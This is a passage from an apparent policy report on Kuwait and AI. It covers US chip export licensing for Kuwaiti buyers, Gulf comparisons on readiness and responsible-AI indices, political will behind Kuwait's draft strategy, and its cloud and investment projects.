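This control applies worldwide, including in Kuwait. A data centre that already provided such a service has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The Kuwaiti government also has a reason to watch for smuggling and hidden Chinese customers, because BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

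Bilateral agreements now matter more than they did under the quota system. The Commerce Department has authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In July 2026 BIS went further for the UAE and moved it from D:4 to A:5, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports. BIS cited the country's defence partnership with the United States and its commitments to protect US technology.

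Even in the UAE, access depends on the buyer. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check that the recipient and all end users are on BIS's list of approved entities. BIS does not appear to have loosened its licensing rules for Kuwait in a similar way.

No published chip licence or US agreement on AI chips names Kuwait. BIS may still have issued licences for the country, since US law generally requires the agency to keep licensing information confidential. The approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia became public because the Commerce Department announced them or officials spoke to reporters. Officials would probably not publicise an order for a Kuwaiti bank in either way.

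### Three buyers

Suppose a Kuwaiti company wants to import one server with eight H100s to run an Arabic language model. The chips have a combined TPP of about 126,000, and each is well over the 2023 threshold. The seller needs a licence whether it ships the server from the United States, Taiwan or a warehouse in Dubai. The Kuwaiti company would normally have to tell the seller who owns the company, where the server will be and what it will be used for.

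This buyer may be worse off than it would have been in Tier 2, where the exception for small orders would have let it import up to 1,700 H100s a year without an individual licence. The new rule removes several of the exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule created, probably including the one for small orders. If so, a start-up with one server would go through the same process as a company filling a data centre. A large Kuwaiti buyer benefits more from the change, because no national quota can run out before its order arrives.

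Buying Chinese chips to avoid the licence is legally risky. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said in guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, as Nextgov reported. The department later softened that wording, but a Kuwaiti company that also relies on US software or suppliers would still face legal risk.

The second buyer is a US cloud company that wants to put several thousand advanced chips in a data centre in Kuwait. It also needs a licence, because the requirement depends on the destination as well as on who owns the chips. The licences for Oracle and other US customers in the UAE show that BIS will approve this kind of project, though it issued them under an AI agreement between the US and UAE governments.

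The November rule extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. For these countries, it exempts companies with US headquarters or a US parent, provided the seller reports the shipments. BIS describes no such exemption for D:4 countries such as Kuwait. A US cloud company could therefore equip a site in Malaysia without a licence but would need one for the same equipment in Kuwait, even though Kuwait is not on the list of high-risk countries.

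Microsoft could open its planned cloud region in Kuwait without waiting for the licence and add advanced AI chips later, because email, file storage and most government databases run on ordinary processors. It could also use chips in another country to answer requests to an AI assistant. The region's opening would therefore not by itself show that BIS had approved AI chips for Kuwait.

Renting chips is the easiest option under US rules. A Kuwaiti university that rents H100s in a data centre in Germany imports nothing. BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules do not cover computing power provided over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position for customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Kuwait is not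 a D:5 country, so the university needs no chip licence to rent, however many chips it uses.

A data centre customer may have to answer questions about its ownership, because data centres must now check their customers for links to D:5 countries and Macau. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuwait and the data centre's other customers from those countries together used more than 12 million TPP, the operator would need a licence to supply the subsidiary.

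The AI Diffusion Rule could have caused more difficulty for Kuwaitis renting computing power abroad, because it controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Cloud providers were supposed to ask some customers whether they planned to take a trained model abroad, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The November rule removed the export category for model weights. Kuwait's own restrictions on sending sensitive data abroad are now more likely to be the main legal obstacle for a Kuwaiti hospital or ministry that rents foreign computing power.

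## How Kuwait compares with its Gulf neighbours

Kuwait ranks last among the six GCC states for its government's readiness to use AI. It is far behind most of its neighbours on policy but much closer to them on infrastructure. Readiness is only one way to compare countries. A government with capable ministries and large data centres can still offer people little protection from harmful uses of AI, and people can use chatbots every day even if their government has no AI plan.

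### Protecting people's rights

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) scores countries on how well they govern AI in line with human rights. The first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2024), covers 138 countries and 19 themes, such as gender equality, public procurement and access to remedies. A researcher in each country answered 98 questions on every theme. The researchers looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks such as laws and strategies, government actions, and work by universities, companies and civil society groups.

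The team then adjusted the results for conditions such as the rule of law and civil freedoms. A good AI law therefore added less to a country's score if officials there were unlikely to apply it.

The first edition's data end in November 2023, about a year before Kuwait released its draft strategy, so readers cannot use them to judge the draft. Kuwait still had an elected parliament then, and CITRA's privacy rules still applied to others besides its licensees.

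The second edition covers 135 countries, with data from November 2023 to September 2025, a period that includes the release of the draft and CITRA's narrower privacy regulation. The Middle East average was 32.07 out of 100, according to Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index*, slightly below the world average of about 35. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) ranks Qatar 52nd with 38.88 points and Saudi Arabia 67th with 33.36. Jordan, which is much poorer than either, came 49th with 40.46. Saudi Arabia's rank shows that money and ambition do not guarantee a high score, since it has one of the largest AI programmes in the region.

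A country's score could change between editions of the index even if its laws did not. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a new set of 38 indicators. Seventeen cover AI policy, five cover the work of civil society organisations and their role in policymaking, and 15 cover wider conditions such as cybersecurity and the rule of law. The last is a penalty for governments that use AI systems with unacceptable risks. The civil society scores no longer cover universities and companies, and the wider conditions are now a separate part of the index.

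It is safer to compare how many of the index's topics a country's policies cover. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* compares groups of countries this way. The Global South's average rose from 2.5 topics to 4.7 between editions, but 78% of the cases the paper found in those countries were non-binding.

Kuwait's draft could get some credit under the new method, because the Center counted draft policies among Africa's non-binding frameworks. The draft covers skills, transparency and safety, which all have their own indicators. It would probably score low on fairness and human oversight, two of the six principles that Albous and colleagues did not find in it.

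The draft would also do poorly on implementation. For each policy, GIRAI recorded whether it was binding and whether it had a responsible body, a plan, a budget and a way to monitor results. Kuwait's draft has a plan and a proposed steering committee but no published budget or indicators.

Countries worldwide score worst on disclosure of the algorithms governments use, which only 18% of them require. Such a rule would let people in Kuwait find out whether a ministry was using crime prediction. The Interior Ministry's plan for patrol robots linked to facial recognition dates from March 2026, after the period the data cover, so it could lower Kuwait's score only in a later edition.

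### Readiness and everyday use

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. The latest edition (Iida, Rahim et al., 2026) ranks 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six areas. The table shows the GCC states' world ranks and scores out of 100.

| Country | World rank | Policy capacity | AI infrastructure | Governance | Public sector adoption | Development and diffusion | Resilience |
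|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 15 | 92 | 63 | 93 | 89 | 54 | 57 |
| UAE | 19 | 73 | 74 | 73 | 97 | 57 | 43 |
| Bahrain | 48 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 83 | 49 | 49 |
| Qatar | 54 | 81 | 58 | 78 | 63 | 45 | 39 |
| Oman | 61 | 89 | 47 | 72 | 71 | 40 | 41 |
| Kuwait | 83 | 35 | 53 | 53 | 51 | 30 | 38 |

These are corrected figures from January 2026. Oxford Insights published a version with errors a month earlier, so some articles may give a different rank for Kuwait.

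Kuwait has the lowest score of the six in every area except infrastructure, where it is ahead of Oman. Its infrastructure score is about 7 points below the average of the other five states, while its policy capacity score is about 41 points below. Policy capacity covers whether a government has a clear national vision for AI, puts resources behind it and works with other countries. The draft status of Kuwait's AI strategy may partly explain its low policy capacity score.

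Wealth does not explain Kuwait's position, since Egypt ranks 52nd and Jordan 63rd with much lower incomes per person. Kuwait's score for public sector adoption is slightly above the Middle East and North Africa average of 48, so its ministries look slow mainly in comparison with those of other Gulf states.

Kuwait also came last among the GCC states in the 2024 edition, with 51 points, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq’s AI readiness* (2025). Oxford Insights used a different method then, with 40 indicators in three areas, so the scores are not comparable. Bahrain moved from fifth in the GCC to third under the new method, but Kuwait stayed last, which makes it less likely that Kuwait's rank depends on the choice of method.

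Microsoft estimates AI adoption, the share of working-age people who use AI tools, from activity on its own platforms, which it adjusts for differences such as internet access. In the second half of 2025, adoption was 64.0% in the UAE, the highest in the world, and 38.3% in Qatar, according to the Government of Jordan's *Jordan Ranks Third in the Arab World and 29th Globally*. Jordan was third among Arab countries with 27%, so the other Gulf states in the ranking were below that level. The world average was 16.3%.

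We can learn little about government from a high rate of use, because people in Kuwait can use a foreign chatbot without any help from CAIT. The figure also does not separate students' use for homework from hospitals' use for diagnosis.

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) describes Kuwait more favourably. BCG's *The GCC AI Pulse* divides countries into four levels, from emergents through practitioners and contenders to pioneers. Kuwait is a practitioner, along with Bahrain, Oman and Qatar, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE are contenders. The category is too broad to show how Kuwait differs from Qatar, which ranks 29 places higher in the Oxford Insights index. BCG could also win consulting work from governments trying to reach the next level.

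BCG's comments on Kuwait are less favourable than the label. Lars Littig, a managing director at the firm, described a "stark contrast" between Kuwait's goals and its skills, investment and innovation, Al Bawaba reported. He suggested, among other things, training more specialists and supporting start-ups, both of which are already in the draft strategy.

### Does Kuwait have the political drive?

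To explain such gaps, Albous and colleagues examined the six Gulf states' AI strategies and related policies up to January 2025. They used the Multiple Streams Framework, a political science model in which policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and the political will to act come together. Two of the researchers coded the texts, and their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

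They found that Kuwait had a clear problem to solve, its dependence on oil, and a strategy that matched it, but lacked the political drive to carry the strategy out. They judged Oman in much the same way and called Bahrain's political commitment weak. They wanted Qatar to push harder for a legal framework on AI. They found the problem, strategy and political drive strongly aligned only in the UAE, with Saudi Arabia close behind.

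The two leaders, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, have institutions and money that Kuwait's strategy lacks. The UAE has a government AI office, an AI council and an AI university founded in 2019. Saudi Arabia has a national data and AI authority and has committed $20 billion to AI by 2030. Qatar, which the researchers put in the weaker group, has announced a $2.5 billion incentive package.

One weakness of the verdict on Kuwait is that the researchers inferred political drive largely from documents, by looking for references to leadership and resources. Officials can push a project hard without writing much about it, particularly in a state where the Cabinet can act by decree. The model also comes from the study of Western democracies, as the researchers acknowledge, while Gulf leaders can raise a problem and approve the solution themselves. The two coders read the texts alike, but their agreement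 is not evidence that the texts reflect what leaders intend.

Later evidence mostly supports them. The government had still not adopted the draft two years after it appeared, and in September 2026 UNDP and CAIT were still assessing what the country's AI priorities should be.

Some evidence counts against the researchers' verdict. The Cabinet has pressed ahead with digital projects, ministries have begun to use Microsoft's AI assistant, and the Interior Ministry has put a price on its robots. These projects show that Kuwaiti officials can act when a single ministry or supplier is in charge. Getting many institutions to follow one plan is harder, and the verdict still holds for that task.

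Kuwait also has a modest regional link on AI. On 8 July 2025, Saudi Arabia's Artificial Intelligence Governance Association and Kuwait's Association of Artificial Intelligence of Things signed a memorandum on AI standards and research, according to *Saudi Arabia and Kuwait’s AI Partnership* by the rights group ECDHR. The group warned that the partnership could entrench repression, given both countries' records. The signatories are associations rather than ministries, so the memorandum is weak evidence of either government's commitment.

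Comparing Oman and Kuwait also shows a limit of readiness rankings. Oxford Insights gives Oman 89 points for policy capacity and Kuwait 35, yet Albous and colleagues found that both lacked the drive to put their strategies into practice. Kuwait might therefore climb the ranking quickly by adopting its strategy, well before the strategy had any noticeable effect in the country.

None of the six states had a comprehensive AI law at the time of the study. The researchers counted four AI governance documents from 2024 in the region, but only one new legal provision on AI. This "soft regulation" is faster because a ministry can revise guidance more easily than a law, and companies can try new products without waiting for permission. But a government can also publish ethical principles and take credit for them without enforcing any.

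Kuwait relies on soft rules more than its neighbours do. The other five Gulf states have personal data protection laws, which the researchers date to 2016 in Qatar, 2019 in Bahrain, 2021 in the UAE, 2022 in Oman and 2023 in Saudi Arabia. Kuwait instead has a privacy regulation for CITRA's licensees and the older E-Transactions Law. Dubai's international financial centre went further in September 2023 with binding rules on how AI and other autonomous systems use personal data. A general data protection law would bring Kuwait level with most of the Gulf, and Kuwait could pass one before finishing its AI strategy.

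### What Kuwait is building and what it is funding

Kuwait's main AI infrastructure project is the cloud region that Microsoft announced in March 2025. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a provider rents out computing power and storage. Kuwait also has an agreement with Google Cloud. GLA & Company says the two partnerships are meant to expand AI-enabled cloud services and bring productivity tools to public agencies.

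Microsoft's cloud region had apparently not opened by October 2026, when Al-Omar spoke of it as still to be established. Such regions often take several years to build, so this is not necessarily a sign of trouble.

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, may have made such projects riskier. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, was optimistic about the Gulf as a whole. That optimism may apply less to Kuwait than to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, because a foreign company can more easily postpone an unopened site than abandon one it already runs. However, there is no public evidence that the war has delayed Kuwait's cloud region.

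The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building on a larger scale than Kuwait. US authorisations allow the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, though they may not have installed that many. Iida and colleagues report that India's government had acquired 38,000 AI processors for its national programme by the end of 2025, only slightly more than each company can buy, and many of the Gulf companies' chips will be newer and faster.

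Private investment follows a similar pattern. Microsoft has pledged up to $8 billion over four years for data centres, cloud computing and training in the UAE, and Oracle plans to invest $14 billion in Saudi Arabia. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) reports that the UAE's largest data centre, part of the Stargate initiative, was under construction in Abu Dhabi in early 2026.

Kuwait's neighbours are also trying to own more of the technology. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain to supply data centres, AI models and applications. In September 2025 researchers at the UAE's AI university released K2 Think, an open-source reasoning model. It has 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it small enough to run on a single server. Kuwait has no comparable state-backed AI company or model, and its agreements with Microsoft and Google make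 it mainly a customer.

That is a reasonable choice for a small country. Kuwait can get modern services without hiring thousands of engineers or paying for chips that may be outdated in a few years. The main risk is depending on a foreign supplier, which could raise its prices or close a service. Having two suppliers reduces that risk if ministries can move their data and software between them. Kuwait could also adapt an open model such as K2 Think, which would cost much less than training one from scratch.

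Kuwait has more weight as an investor. The Kuwait Investment Authority, the sovereign wealth fund that manages the state's oil savings, has a part in Helix Digital Infrastructure, a venture with more than $10 billion committed as of June 2026. If Helix builds its data centres abroad, Kuwait will earn a share of any profits, but its hospitals and ministries will have no more computing power than before. The fund's possible role in global digital infrastructure is therefore not necessarily a step towards embedding AI across Kuwait, although GLA & Company presents it as one.

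The fund could still use the investment to help Kuwait at home by negotiating for Helix to build a site in the country, which would need US chip licences, or to reserve some capacity elsewhere for Kuwaiti users. Even without such terms, the investment serves New Kuwait 2035's aim of reducing the country's dependence on oil.
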